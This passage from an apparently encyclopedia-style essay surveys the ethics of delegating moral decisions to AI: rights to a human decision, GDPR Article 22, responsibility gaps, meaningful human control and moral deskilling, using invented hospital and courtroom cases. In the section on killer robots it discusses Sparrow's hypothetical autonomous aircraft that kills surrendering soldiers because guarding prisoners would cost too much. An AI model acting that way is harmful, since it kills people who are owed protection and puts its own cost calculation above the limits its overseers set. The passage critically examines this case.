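Semler considers describing Camilla as deferring to the system, or as committing herself to decide based on its result, but says it doesn't matter for her argument whether we call this delegating or deferring. However, if Camilla makes the final decision based on the result, the dismissal is her action, and Fabiana can object to it directly. Fabiana may also complain that nobody at the company thought about her work before ending her job. Semler's argument is stronger when no human acts after the system does, as when an autonomous weapon selects a target and fires.

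### Low stakes and waivers

Semler would still allow delegation when the stakes are low for the potential victim and delegating doesn't significantly shrink the delegator's own moral life. For example, an AI-assisted calendar makes a slightly moral decision when it gives one colleague's meeting priority over another's, but nobody's standing suffers much if it chooses badly.

Semler also allows the affected person to waive her claim. Fabiana might prefer the machine, or be satisfied with compensation if it makes a mistake, but Semler insists that the choice is Fabiana's, not Camilla's. Most employers that use such a system probably don't ask the people it affects.

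### Bearing the moral weight

Semler's case for a human decider rests largely on the complaints people can make when decisions go wrong. Susienka (2026) argues in *Bearing the Moral Weight* that in some cases having a machine decide would be an injustice even if human experts agreed that its decision was right.

Susienka is mainly concerned with people who already have duties to those they decide about. A judge owes the defendant justice and respect, a doctor has duties of care to his patients, and citizens have duties to one another. She also chooses these roles because their decisions usually allow time for thought, unlike those of a self-driving car about to crash.

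The argument relies on the philosopher Stephen Darwall's idea of recognition respect, which means giving someone's standing as a person its proper weight when deciding how to treat them. People don't have to earn this respect, unlike admiration. Susienka argues that in high-stakes decisions it requires somebody to "bear the moral weight", and that a human being must endorse the judgement for this particular person, knowing what it will mean for that person's life. Someone who receives a life sentence, or learns that nobody will pay for a life-saving treatment, deserves to hear the decision from a decider who understands what it means for them, not from someone who only reads out a machine's conclusion.

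Susienka considers the suggestion that a fair machine would treat everyone as moral equals by judging them all in the same way. She replies that people can receive equal treatment without recognition, which involves being seen by someone who takes them seriously.

She also expects critics to say that she unfairly assumes AI systems aren't agents. She grants that many of them pursue goals and respond to their surroundings, but denies that they can take responsibility for a judgement because, in her view, they lack self-consciousness, emotions and the human vulnerability that makes compassion possible. Even if a machine could take responsibility, she thinks it would be a separate question whether people should give their responsibilities to something that doesn't have the same relationships with others.

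A more practical suggestion is to have a human check the machine's output and overrule it when necessary. Susienka doubts that reviewers would overrule it often, because they would face psychological and institutional pressure to agree, and frequent disagreement would undermine the efficiency that justified using the machine. Review also adds distance between the decider and the person affected.

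### What must the human do?

Susienka's argument allows more use of software than her conclusion might suggest. If Goodwill reads both files, considers the software's recommendation, agrees with it and tells Suarez herself, she has endorsed the judgement as her own. Susienka's argument permits taking advice in this way, so long as the endorsement is genuine. It is harder to say whether Goodwill bears the weight of the decision if she spends 30 seconds on each file.

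In another version, the software makes the decision and Goodwill can't change it, but she reads Suarez's file, sits down with him and an interpreter, and explains why he has to wait. She has recognised his situation and hasn't treated him as a data point. But she can't honestly tell him that she thought about his claim and decided against it. If Susienka is right, this matters to him even when the result would have been the same. Some patients would surely agree, but others might care much more about whether Goodwill was kind and the decision was fair.

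Susienka also objects that machines judge people by statistics. She says she deserves a judgement about her own case, not a report about people who resemble her in a few respects. She adds that probability reveals nothing about any individual case, but that claim is too strong. If 80 percent of patients with Suarez's kind of tumour get worse during a month's delay, Goodwill has good reason to worry about Suarez. Human judges and doctors also generalise from earlier cases, often with less data. A language model that read Suarez's entire file would use more individual detail than a doctor who had glanced at his age and insurance status.

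Her argument about citizens doesn't depend on this objection. A judge who has to impose a harsh sentence on someone in front of her may begin to ask whether the law is fair. A machine that imposed the same sentence wouldn't raise the question, and people in general might stop asking it. This concerns everyone who lives under the law, not only the defendant.

### A right to a human decision

Some writers would give these concerns legal force through a right to a human decision, which would entitle people to have a human make certain decisions about them, however accurate the machine. Tasioulas (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence, Humanistic Ethics*, explains the idea by comparing cancer diagnosis with criminal sentencing. For a diagnosis, accuracy may be all that matters, and few patients care whether it comes from a doctor or a machine. But handing sentencing to a robot judge seems to sacrifice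 something, even if its sentences are less biased and more consistent than a human's.

Tasioulas argues that replacing human judges with machines would sacrifice reciprocity among fellow citizens, which he considers central to the rule of law. A human judge lives under the law she applies and can be held to account for how she applies it, whereas a machine has no share in human solidarity. Tasioulas also doubts that a machine could give a defendant the right kind of explanation for sending him to prison, because machine learning works so differently from human reasoning. Language models can now produce readable explanations, but these may not give the real reasons for their verdicts.

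Allocating a hospital bed involves both kinds of task, because someone has to estimate how quickly Suarez's tumour will grow and compare his claim with Webster's. The distinction therefore supports dividing the work between the software and Goodwill.

A white paper from Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI (2024) proposes a "qualified" right to a human decision, which would prohibit AI systems from making certain decisions and allow people to opt out of others or appeal against them. A prohibition protects people whether or not they want protection. An opt-out leaves the choice to each person, and an appeal brings in a human only after the machine has decided.

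Susienka cites the legal scholar Aziz Huq as an advocate of such a right, but Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, mostly argues against it. He examines four possible justifications:

- **Accuracy across the population.** People might make fewer mistakes than machines.
- **Participation.** People might need a human decider in order to take part and offer reasons.
- **The quality of the decision.** Machines might fail to consider people as individuals or give reasons for their conclusions.
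- **Effects on society.** Machine decisions might shift power in harmful ways.

Huq concludes that none of these provides a general justification. *A Right to a Better Decision*, a Regulatory Review piece on his article, notes that human deciders have many of the same faults. For example, Huq isn't convinced that machines are more opaque than people. He adds that humans take part in every machine decision, because they design the system and choose its data, so the dispute is about when they should be involved. Insisting on human decisions can also lead to worse results. In 2018 Flint, Michigan, stopped using a highly effective program for locating defective water pipes after pressure from residents, and the city found far fewer of them once humans made the decisions instead.

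He proposes a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision" instead, meaning a decision by a system that works properly and protects privacy, equality and due process. But he says machines shouldn't be used for decisions that involve "ethical or otherwise morally charged judgments", because predictive programs need something definite to predict, such as whether a pipe is defective, and which person has the stronger moral claim isn't definite in that way. So he would presumably leave the choice between Webster and Suarez to Goodwill, as Susienka would. His reason may be less persuasive for language models, which can weigh considerations without predicting a single measurable outcome.

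Letting people appeal to a human may be a sensible compromise, but it can add errors as well as correct them. Huq retells the story of Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who was refused housing assistance after an automated background check wrongly flagged her. One conscientious person looked into the result and found the mistake. But Psyche's *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong* points out that appeals can also increase the number of errors, for instance if wealthy parents persuade human reviewers to raise grades that were correctly low.

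In an invented example, a machine marks 1,000 exams and gets 50 grades wrong. A hundred students appeal. The reviewers correct 80 percent of the wrong grades but also wrongly change 20 percent of the correct ones. If 40 of the 100 students had wrong grades, the reviewers correct 32 and wrongly change 12, which reduces the total from 50 errors to 30. If only 10 had wrong grades, the reviewers correct 8 and wrongly change 18, and the total rises to 60. The same reviewers can therefore reduce or increase the number of errors, depending on how many of the students who appeal had wrong grades.

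This doesn't refute Susienka, since she thinks people deserve a human decision for reasons other than accuracy. But when an appeal takes a fair grade or a hospital bed from somebody else, respecting the person who appeals harms that other person.

### What Article 22 grants

The best-known legal version of the right is Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018. The article gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them.

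The idea is older than Article 22. In 1978 France prohibited courts from basing a judgement about someone's conduct on automatic processing that profiled their personality, and a 1995 European directive required member states to create a right much like Article 22. Huq found that these laws had little practical effect, and that there is little evidence of why the directive's drafters included the right. A court looking for the moral purpose of Article 22 would therefore get little help from its history.

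Article 22 has exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by EU or national law, or based on the person's explicit consent. According to official guidance that Huq cites, Article 22 also doesn't cover a decision if a human meaningfully reviews the result and takes other factors into account. Huq pointed out in 2020 that the regulation didn't explain how to judge the quality of this review. Tech Policy Press's *Human in the Loop Systems Are No Panacea for AI Accountability* makes the same criticism, though it notes that Article 22 also gives people a right to obtain human intervention.

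If Suarez were a patient in the EU and the software assigned the bed on its own, he could try to rely on Article 22, unless an exception applied. If Goodwill considered both files before following the software's recommendation, Suarez probably couldn't. If she approved every recommendation without thinking, he could argue that the software had effectively made the decision, but he might find that difficult to prove.

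The article is a safeguard against having no human involved, but it doesn't guarantee what Susienka wants. A tired official might satisfy the law by reviewing Suarez's file and finding an irrelevant reason to agree with the software, without ever thinking about what the delay would mean for Suarez.

American law has no exact equivalent. Huq observes that if replacing a criminal jury with a judge violates the constitutional right to a jury trial, replacing it with a machine presumably does too. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected a defendant's challenge to the use of an algorithmic risk score in his sentencing, but held that such a score may not be the determining factor in whether an offender can safely be supervised in the community.

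### A defendant who prefers the machine

Loomis objected to an algorithm, but another defendant might want one. Imagine that Marta belongs to a minority. The local judge usually sentences members of that minority to five years in prison and other people to three for the same offence. A machine would give her three. We can see that the judge is treating her unfairly by comparing the sentences, even if we don't know what the ideal sentence is. If Marta asks for the machine, do the arguments from dignity give the court a reason to refuse?

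Recognition respect doesn't seem to require Marta to appear before the human judge. He may look her in the face and feel the gravity of his decision, but he doesn't give her standing as a person its proper weight. She must choose between a human who denies her recognition and a machine that can't offer any. It would be perverse to force her to appear before the judge for the sake of her own dignity. Susienka accepts something like this. She says she doesn't want to prevent people from having AI judges, and mentions people who have experienced a pattern of biased treatment.

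The argument from reciprocity has a similar problem. Tasioulas values judgement by a fellow citizen, but this judge isn't treating Marta as a fellow citizen. Semler could say that Marta would at least have a complaint against the judge, which she wouldn't have against the machine. But bias is hard to prove in a single case, and a complaint is poor compensation for two extra years in prison. Also, under Semler's waiver, Marta can decide for herself.

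An obvious alternative is to give Marta a fair human judge. Solove and Matsumi (2023), in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, criticise arguments that machines would decide better because human deciders are flawed, and say that decisions about people involve special emotional and moral considerations. Marta can agree with all of this and still want the machine, because she only needs it to be better than the judge she has. If the court can offer her a fair judge, her case for the machine becomes much weaker.

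She also needs to know that the machine is fair. Susienka describes COMPAS, a program that American courts have used to predict reoffending. It was more likely to wrongly label black people high-risk and white people low-risk. The program's owner rejects many of the criticisms. A defendant who chose such a machine to escape a biased judge could face the same bias.

Even an informed choice may not be free. *Inalienable Due Process in an Age of AI* (2021) argues that nobody should induce vulnerable people to give up basic rights, even if some utilitarians would predict that they'd be better off. Suppose the court offered Marta a machine's verdict tomorrow or a human hearing after six months in jail. She would probably take the machine's verdict, but that would tell us little about what she thought of human judges. The court could remove this pressure by offering both options equally soon. The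 judge's bias also puts pressure on her, and the court can't remove that so easily, because the state that offers her a way to avoid him also keeps him in his job.

Her choice also affects other people. Susienka warns that using AI to deal with failing institutions reduces the incentive to train and hire the humans who could repair them. If every defendant from Marta's minority chose the machine, the judge would face fewer complaints and might never have to change. That risk is a good reason to remove him, but it does not justify making Marta serve two extra years in the meantime.

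Her case therefore supports a waivable right more than a universal prohibition. A waiver works best when the decision is mainly about one person. Webster and Suarez want the same bed, so if Suarez asks for the software and Webster asks for Goodwill, the hospital can't grant both requests.

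## Who answers for a delegated decision

Suarez, the patient who loses the bed, may want someone to answer for the decision, however the hospital divides the work between Goodwill and the software. If Goodwill made the decision, Suarez knows whom to ask. If the software made it by misreading his record, he might turn to the doctors, the board or the company that built the software. All of them might truthfully say that they took every reasonable precaution and did not foresee the mistake.

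Philosophers usually hold that a person is to blame for a harm only if she had enough control over what happened and either knew the relevant facts or was in a position to find them out. A nurse who gives a fatal injection because someone jogged her arm lacked control. If she gave it because someone had switched the labels, she lacked knowledge, though we might still blame her if she should have checked.

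Suarez might want more than someone to blame. *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (Danaher, 2022) describes a classification that separates a culpability gap (nobody to blame) from an accountability gap (nobody to explain the harm publicly) and a compensation gap (nobody to pay for it). Closing one gap may leave the others open.

### How the gap arises

The idea of a responsibility gap goes back to *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004), which begins with ordinary products. Someone who burns his house down while using a candle properly is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible. This division is fair because users know what a candle normally does and so can control it.

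Matthias thinks that machines which keep learning after they are sold upset the usual division of responsibility between manufacturer and operator. He imagines a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and one day leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, so she misses an important meeting. The building's managers did nothing unusual. The manufacturer couldn't predict the delay, because the lift had changed its own settings since it was installed. The delay isn't a manufacturing defect either, since a machine that learns by trial and error has to make errors. Matthias concludes that society must either give up such machines, which he considers unrealistic, or accept that sometimes nobody is responsible for what they do.

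Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applies similar reasoning to war. He imagines that an aircraft controlled by a sophisticated AI system bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and clearly want to surrender. The system made no targeting error. It may have calculated that guarding prisoners would require too many resources. A human pilot who did this would be charged with a war crime, so Sparrow asks whom we should charge instead.

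The programmers may have warned the army that the weapon could attack the wrong targets. More importantly, a machine that learns from experience and makes its own choices can do things its programmers neither predicted nor chose. Sparrow compares blaming the programmers for those actions to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

The commanding officer seems a better candidate, but blaming her becomes less fair as the machine makes more of the choice itself. An officer who orders an artillery barrage is responsible for the shells that land off target. This weapon, however, picks its own targets, and the officer's orders influence that choice without determining it.

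The last candidate for blame is the machine itself. Sparrow holds that we can blame only what we could punish, and that punishment has to make the offender suffer. An army could lock the machine up or destroy it, but it's hard to believe that the machine would suffer in a way that mattered to the victims' families. If it could suffer in that way, it would be a person whose death in battle we should mourn, and replacing soldiers with machines would no longer spare anyone.

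Sparrow concludes that armies shouldn't use autonomous weapons, because fighting justly requires that someone can be held responsible for the deaths. He thinks this is the least we owe our enemies, and that relatives of the dead are entitled to know who killed them and why. An army could declare that the commanding officer is always responsible, but it would then risk punishing her for something she couldn't control.

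The argument requires a machine independent enough that the officer no longer makes the decision, but not so independent that the machine itself can be blamed. Sparrow says that existing weapons aren't this independent and are more like long-range artillery. To show that the combination is possible, he points to child soldiers, who make their own choices but are too young to answer for them. The comparison also suggests a reply to him, because most people blame commanders who send children into battle both for recruiting them and for the killings. If that is fair, a commander can be responsible for killings that she didn't choose individually.

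### Tracing the harm to the people who delegated

Porter (2021) develops this kind of reply in *Moral responsibility for unforeseen harms caused by autonomous systems*. In one of her examples, a self-driving car takes a detour down a street striped with tree shadows. A child runs out, and the shadows delay the car's sensors. The car alerts its passenger, Jacinta, to take over, but gives her too little time, and it hits the child.

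Porter accepts that nobody had the usual control or knowledge at the moment of the crash. She argues that responsibility still traces back to the people who delegated the driving. She calls these people principals and the car their proxy. Some principals, like Jacinta, are close to the event, while others, such as the people who designed and approved the car, made their decisions much earlier.

She then separates attributability from blame. The harm is *attributable* to the principals, which means it is fair to assess them morally on the basis of it. Whether they are also *blameworthy* depends on their decision to delegate. They are to blame if they were negligent, if they failed to consider moral values when they assessed the risk, or if the purpose of delegating didn't justify imposing that risk.

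In the hospital, this would make the board and the developers answerable for the harm to Suarez even if they never foresaw it. They would be to blame if, for example, they had bought the software only to save the cost of a night-shift doctor. If they had bought it to save lives and had tested it thoroughly, the harm would still be attributable to them, but nobody would be to blame. Porter's account therefore closes the gap in attribution but not the gap in blame. A defender could say this is right, because nobody deserves blame when a careful decision has an unlucky outcome. Sparrow would presumably answer that the surrendering soldiers weren't killed by bad luck, since something deliberately chose to kill them.

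A simpler reply is that somebody was usually at fault. As Eggert describes this view, a person who activates a system may be reckless if she knows that it might cause wrongful harm, and negligent if she doesn't know. A board that skipped the review after 500 cases would be easy to fault on these grounds.

Taken literally, however, the view would make almost everyone guilty. Surgeons know that some of their patients will die in surgery, but they aren't reckless if the risk is worth taking. If the view allows for reasonable risks, it no longer covers hospitals that took proper care, and the puzzle was about those hospitals. Still, many actual failures may involve ordinary carelessness, and in those cases talk of a gap could give the people responsible an undeserved excuse.

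### Taking responsibility and sharing it

One proposal for closing the gap is that a senior officer should agree, as a condition of her post, to accept blame and punishment for whatever her autonomous weapons do. But blame implies fault. If the officer was careful, she can't make herself blameworthy by agreeing to be blamed, just as nobody can make himself hateful by announcing that people may hate him. If she was careless, she is to blame even without the agreement.

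Kiener (2025) suggests, more modestly, that taking responsibility might be a normative power. We use such a power when we consent, because saying so changes what other people may do to us. Similarly, someone might make herself *answerable* for a harm, before or after it happens, without becoming blameworthy for it. A member of the hospital board could tell Suarez, "I will answer for this error." She would then owe him an explanation without having to pretend that she did wrong.

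Kiener's book centres on a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. We would think badly of him if he shrugged and drove on, even though we don't blame him for the death. The example makes it plausible that people can have a duty to answer for harms that weren't their fault.

But the officer and the board member may decline to volunteer, and the people with the most to lose are the most likely to decline. Eggert asks whether accepting responsibility could be an enforceable duty, perhaps for those who expect to benefit from the system. If it could, people would be responsible mainly because of that duty, not because they chose to take responsibility. An explanation is also worth less when nobody understands why the software misread the record. Kiener himself argues in *AI and Responsibility* that the problem with AI is better described as an abundance of responsibility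 than as a gap.

In *Delegating Responsibilities to Intelligent Autonomous Systems*, Dodig Crnkovic, Basti and Holstein (2025) reject the search for one responsible individual. They treat responsibility as a role that people and machines share within a system. They also want engineers to build ethical guidelines into the machines, because the machines may act too fast and on too large a scale for people to supervise.

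This is a sensible way to prevent harm. The hospital can make one team responsible for checking that records load correctly, another for watching the error rate, and the software for flagging files it can't read. After something goes wrong, though, the software's share of the responsibility is of no use to Suarez, because he can't get an apology or money from software. Erskine (2024), in *AI and the future of IR*, a paper on international relations, regards present AI systems as tools and warns that treating them as if they could bear blame leads people to misplace responsibility in war.

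Erskine thinks that organisations can be moral agents, because they can deliberate about what they do and act on the result. Suarez could therefore hold the hospital responsible even if no individual was at fault. For example, if five departments each made a small, forgivable omission, the hospital may be to blame for failing to coordinate them. This argument doesn't make the hospital responsible if it was careful as an organisation, since the control and knowledge conditions presumably apply to it too.

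### Compensation without blame

Suarez may care more about paying for treatment and supporting his family than about finding a culprit. Eggert points out that people can owe compensation for a harm without being morally responsible for it. They might owe it because they caused the harm, benefited from what led to it, or belong to the community that has to deal with it. Victims can still have a claim to compensation after the wrongdoer has died and can no longer pay.

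Institutions already cover some losses without blaming an individual. Matthias gives the example of a Mars rover that falls into a hole during a sandstorm. Radio signals take 20 minutes to reach it, so we don't blame the technician steering it from Earth, and society bears the loss. Taxes and insurance spread many such costs. Danaher similarly suggests social insurance funds that would pay people harmed by machines without making any individual liable.

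A fund would probably resolve the financial part of the worry about gaps, but Suarez still wouldn't learn why he lost the bed. A fund that pays the same whoever caused the harm also gives hospitals little reason to be careful, though it could charge higher premiums to hospitals with more errors, as insurers do with drivers. Eggert also thinks something would be missing even if everyone were paid, because the world is in better moral order when wrongdoers make amends themselves than when somebody else does it for them.

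### Fewer harms or more accountability

Even after these replies, delegating to machines may still leave some harms for which nobody is to blame. Sparrow treats such harms as a reason not to delegate at all, at least in war. Eggert considers cases where machines would also cause fewer harms than people would, so that reducing harm conflicts with being able to rectify it.

She grants that rectifying wrongs has value of its own. If a human and a machine would do equal amounts of harm, being able to hold someone accountable would be a reason to prefer the human. But if the machine would do less harm, she thinks it would be "fetishistic" to prefer the human merely to have someone to hold accountable.

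She argues that the preference would treat people as means of righting wrongs, whether by paying compensation or by receiving it. She also argues that it would be incoherent, because we care whether a harm was wrongful only because we care about people's rights. It makes no sense to let more people suffer harm they have a right not to suffer just so that more of the harm counts as a violation of their rights.

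Insisting on human deciders so that someone can be held accountable could harm more patients. In the invented example of 10,000 bed disputes, it would harm 369 more patients on average than using a machine with an early review. The hospital might also find few people to blame, since most errors by tired doctors are honest mistakes. If one in ten of the humans' 600 errors was somebody's fault, the hospital would gain someone to blame in 60 cases.

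Sparrow can reply to this, because he also defends accountability by its results. If nobody could be prosecuted for war crimes, armies would probably commit more of them. A commander who knew that no one would answer for a massacre might order a machine to fight in ways that made one likely. Blame would then help prevent harm, and any comparison would have to include its long-term effects. That is a good reason to distrust a comparison based on a short trial. But if a machine still caused fewer harms once those effects were counted, this reply would fail, and Sparrow would have to rely on his claim that we owe our enemies someone who answers for their deaths.

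Eggert doesn't say how much weight accountability should have when the difference in harm is small, and she thinks the weight may vary by case. She adds that using a machine would also change *who* is harmed. Self-driving cars might save many people from drunk drivers but kill a few pedestrians who would otherwise have been safe, and the number of lives saved is unlikely to console those pedestrians' families.

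### When a gap might be welcome

Danaher argues that we should sometimes welcome responsibility gaps, which almost everyone else in this debate regards as a drawback. His reason is that some choices are tragic, by which he means that two obligations or values conflict, no decision can satisfy both, and the one the decider sacrifices still has a claim on her afterwards. His example is a doctor who can save either an 80-year-old or a 50-year-old.

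He takes the idea of a lasting claim from the philosopher Bernard Williams, who compared moral conflicts with conflicts of belief and of desire. Someone who thinks he married on a Friday stops believing it when a calendar shows that the date was a Saturday. But someone who wants to spend the summer both on a Caribbean island and at a university in New York can do only one, and will go on wondering about the other. Williams thought that moral conflicts are like conflicts of desire. The doctor may have chosen as well as anyone could and still feel that she failed the patient who died.

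Danaher describes three ways to cope with such choices. People can persuade themselves that nothing was lost, which is comforting but false. They can decide and accept the burden, which often brings guilt and unfair blame. Or they can hand the choice to somebody else, who then carries the burden, like Facebook's content moderators, who look at traumatic material so that other people don't have to. A machine can take over the choice without suffering from it, but this helps only if we don't trace the blame back to whoever delegated. Danaher therefore thinks it is sometimes better not to close the responsibility gap.

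His argument applies only when the choice is tragic and we are confident that the machine is reliable and takes account of the values in conflict. Approving an insurance claim that plainly meets the criteria isn't tragic. Neither is misreading Suarez's record, because a correct reading wouldn't have sacrificed anything of value. The argument could excuse the hospital for a well-informed choice between two patients with equally strong claims, but not for a preventable error.

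Even for tragic choices, a coin toss would relieve Goodwill of the burden more easily. Danaher answers that some tragic choices still need weighing, such as how to divide a budget between hospitals when many considerations matter and every division involves some loss. That seems right, but if some divisions are better than others, the people who lose out have more reason to ask whether this was one of the worse ones, and somebody ought to be able to tell them.

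Another worry is that organisations will call their choices tragic to escape blame. Critics accused Facebook of something similar when it pointed to the complexity of its algorithms after they had helped advertisers target antisemites. Danaher wants institutions to discuss openly, before they delegate, whether a choice is really tragic. This is a useful safeguard, but it fits badly with his suggestion that we should sometimes prefer an opaque system because it hides painful trade-offs. If nobody can see how the software weighs a patient's age against his waiting time, it will be hard to be confident that the weighting is acceptable.

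We could also stop blaming people like Goodwill for choices that had no good option. Danaher doubts that we can easily change this habit, and he expects people who make such choices to feel guilty even if nobody accuses them. How bad that guilt is depends on whether it is appropriate. A virtue ethicist who thinks Goodwill ought to regret sending a patient home won't count sparing her that regret as a benefit of the software.

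### Keeping a human in control

Many governments and campaigners want to prevent the gap by requiring meaningful human control. The phrase comes from the debate on autonomous weapons, and people who invoke it disagree about what makes control meaningful. In an influential account, the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven set two conditions. The system must respond to the relevant reasons of the people who design and use it, and at least one of those people must understand what it can do and recognise their own responsibility for it.

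These conditions don't require a person to approve every decision. A hospital board might satisfy them by setting the rule for allocating beds, learning how the software fails and checking its results. Many proposals go further and require a person to approve each recommendation before anyone acts on it.

Sparrow accepts that requiring a human to approve each shot would avoid the responsibility gap for a while, but expects armies to abandon the requirement. Battles are getting faster, and a human who needs several seconds to approve a shot will lose to a machine that needs none. The enemy can also jam the link between the weapon and its operator. Once one country removes the human, the others will have a strong incentive to follow.

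Limited budgets can keep hospitals from having a person check a program's decisions. Matthias discusses a program that looks for lung cancer in places with no experienced pathologist. Having a pathologist check each result would solve the problem of responsibility, but anyone who could provide one wouldn't need the program.

Lawmakers have nonetheless made human oversight one of their main safeguards. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, and override or stop it. A law that took effect in July 2026 postponed these duties to December 2027 for most high-risk systems and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

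The Act doesn't cover military systems. States discuss autonomous weapons under the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, where decisions require consensus, and they have not yet agreed on a binding treaty. A group of government experts is due to report to the convention's review conference in November 2026 on what an agreement might contain.

Oversight rules can also do harm by providing someone to blame for an accident they couldn't have prevented. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, names this problem after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and the people behind it.

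Elish's main historical example is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The operators had no direct gauge for the water level, and their other readings suggested there was too much water. They shut off the emergency pumps, and over a third of the uranium in the core melted. Newspapers blamed human error. The operators made the accident worse, but other people had designed the control room, and the plant's managers had known for weeks about the clogged pipe whose repair set off the accident.

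Elish sees the same pattern in a crash in Arizona in March 2018, when a self-driving Uber car killed a woman who was walking her bicycle across the road. A safety driver sat at the wheel to take over in an emergency. When Elish wrote, the driver faced possible charges of vehicular manslaughter. Jacinta, in Porter's example, would be just as convenient to blame, because the car had formally handed control to her a moment before it hit the child.

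Goodwill could end up in the same position. Suppose the hospital asks her to confirm each of the software's decisions, gives her 30 seconds per file and questions her whenever she disagrees. If she approves the decision that harms Suarez, the records will show that a doctor authorised it. But she had too little time to find the mistake, so she meets neither condition for blame, and the managers who set the time limit are more to blame.

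A hospital can check whether a reviewer's control is real by secretly inserting files with known errors and seeing how many she catches. If she catches nearly all of them, it is fair to hold her responsible for an error she carelessly lets through. If she misses most of them, the hospital needs to give her more time or fewer files. Until it does, the people who designed the arrangement should answer for the errors she was supposed to catch.

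## What delegating does to the person who delegates

Suppose the hospital's software chooses well between patients and the board has agreed to answer for the software's mistakes. Goodwill no longer makes these decisions, and after a few years she may be worse at making them. Virtue ethicists object to this even if no patient suffers as a result. Economists and psychologists have studied how people behave when they can hand a decision to a machine, and some of their results suggest that people act less ethically when they have that option.

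### Learning to judge by judging

Aristotle held that people become just by doing just acts, much as they become builders by building. In hard cases this takes practical wisdom, the ability to see what matters in a particular situation and respond well to it. A doctor with practical wisdom would notice that the ulcer prescription in Suarez's file matters morally, and would also know how much it matters. She can't learn this from a textbook. She learns it by making decisions, seeing what happens to her patients and listening to colleagues who judge better than she does. This leads to an argument against delegation:

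1. People acquire and keep practical wisdom by making moral decisions.
2. Someone who hands such decisions to a machine makes fewer of them.
3. So she will probably end up with less practical wisdom.
4. Practical wisdom is part of a good life, and people need it for the decisions they can't hand over.
5. So people have a reason not to delegate moral decisions, even to a machine that decides well.

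The philosopher Shannon Vallor gave the best-known version of this argument in *Moral Deskilling and Upskilling in a New Machine Age* (2015). Moral deskilling is the loss of moral perception and judgement through lack of practice. Vallor adapted the idea from debates about factory automation, which made the skills of machinists and other craft workers less valuable. She applied it to technologies including autonomous weapons and social robots. An army whose weapons chose their own targets would give its soldiers little practice in deciding when to hold fire. For Vallor, moral skills are necessary for virtue but not sufficient, since a skilled person may not care enough to use them.

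Semler points out that the worry doesn't depend on virtue ethics, because anyone who sometimes has to make moral decisions needs the skills. A hospital might suddenly need those skills. In the invented example of 10,000 bed disputes, the doctors who took over from a flawed machine made 570 errors. If years of relying on software had doubled their error rate, they would have made 1,140.

It is unclear how much skill Goodwill would lose. She also makes moral decisions when she breaks bad news to a family or deals with a careless junior doctor. If moral judgement is a general skill, these decisions may be enough to maintain it. If it is specific to each kind of decision, she could become much worse at allocating beds and stay good at everything else. Delegation is more worrying for trainees, who might never learn to allocate beds.

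### Making and acting

Sison and Redín (2021), in *A neo-aristotelian perspective on the need for artificial moral agents (AMAs)*, use Aristotle's distinction between making (*poiesis*) and acting (*praxis*) to explain what delegation leaves out. Making produces something separate from the maker, and we judge it by the product. A chair can be equally good whether a carpenter or a machine made it. The point of acting lies in the agent, who becomes more generous, for example, by giving generously. Someone who gives only for publicity acts less well, even though the charity receives the same amount. On this view, computers are instruments for making things and can be useful or useless, but only humans can act well or badly.

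Allocating a bed involves both. It produces a schedule, and software might produce a better one than Goodwill would. It also gives her a chance to act fairly. Suarez presumably cares far more about the schedule. A hospital exists mainly for its patients, so it would be wrong to give them worse decisions to improve the doctors' characters. The distinction identifies something that delegation loses, but it doesn't show that the loss outweighs the benefit of a better schedule.

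Choosing to delegate is itself an action. Sison and Redín imagine someone who ignores the instructions for a self-driving car and sits in the back seat on a busy highway. She doesn't want to crash, but she freely does something that makes a crash likely, so they hold her responsible if it happens. Handing over a decision about a hospital bed can also be sensible or reckless, and people need practical wisdom to tell the difference. Sison and Redín therefore favour judging each use of a machine in its context.

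### A world with few moral decisions

Semler presents an extreme version of the worry about delegation in a thought experiment called Moral Shrinking. In it, AI systems become accurate and reliable at a wide range of moral decisions, though they still aren't moral agents. People outsource all such decisions to them, which leaves people with little to do except set up the systems. Semler thinks this would be worse than the present world, even if people took full responsibility for whatever the systems did.

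Semler's main reason is that moral action is valuable in itself. Someone who avoids relationships will never have her heart broken but will miss an important part of life, and Semler thinks the same is true of someone who avoids moral decisions. The loss depends, in her view, on how large a share of their moral decisions people give up and how important those decisions are. She doesn't claim that 101 moral actions are always better than 100. She also expects people who outsource moral decisions to become more isolated, since dealing with one another morally is a way of being connected.

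One might object that people in this world still make a moral decision whenever they choose to delegate. Semler replies that they have replaced a difficult moral decision with an easier one. This is true of Goodwill if she only has to press a button, but less true of a board that has to decide how the software should weigh a patient's age against his waiting time.

It is also unclear why having fewer moral decisions to make would be a loss. If the hospital opened ten more intensive care beds, Goodwill would rarely have to choose between patients, and nobody would regret her lack of practice. Semler could answer that extra beds remove the conflict between patients, whereas software leaves the conflict in place and removes the person who used to respond to it. That difference is real, but it suggests that what matters is responding properly to people's claims, which would count in favour of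 a machine that saved more patients. Semler assumes that the machine and the human would decide equally well. Without that assumption, Semler would have to weigh the value of Goodwill's moral life against the lives of her patients.

The thought experiment is about outsourcing everything, and a hospital that buys one program outsources far less. Paul Formosa and Malcolm Ryan, whose defence of artificial moral agents Sison and Redín discuss, similarly reply that deskilling is a problem only if delegation is widespread, and only in some domains. Sison and Redín ask why anyone would limit such machines to a few people or domains if they are beneficial, and who would set the limits. Each hospital could reasonably think its own purchase made little difference, even if all the purchases together left a generation of doctors without practice in making moral decisions.

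Rules that require people to make decisions themselves may not prevent this. Semler observes that if Camilla's company made its executives responsible for choosing whom to dismiss, it would have an incentive to rewrite their job descriptions so they could delegate the choice.

### When attention is part of the duty

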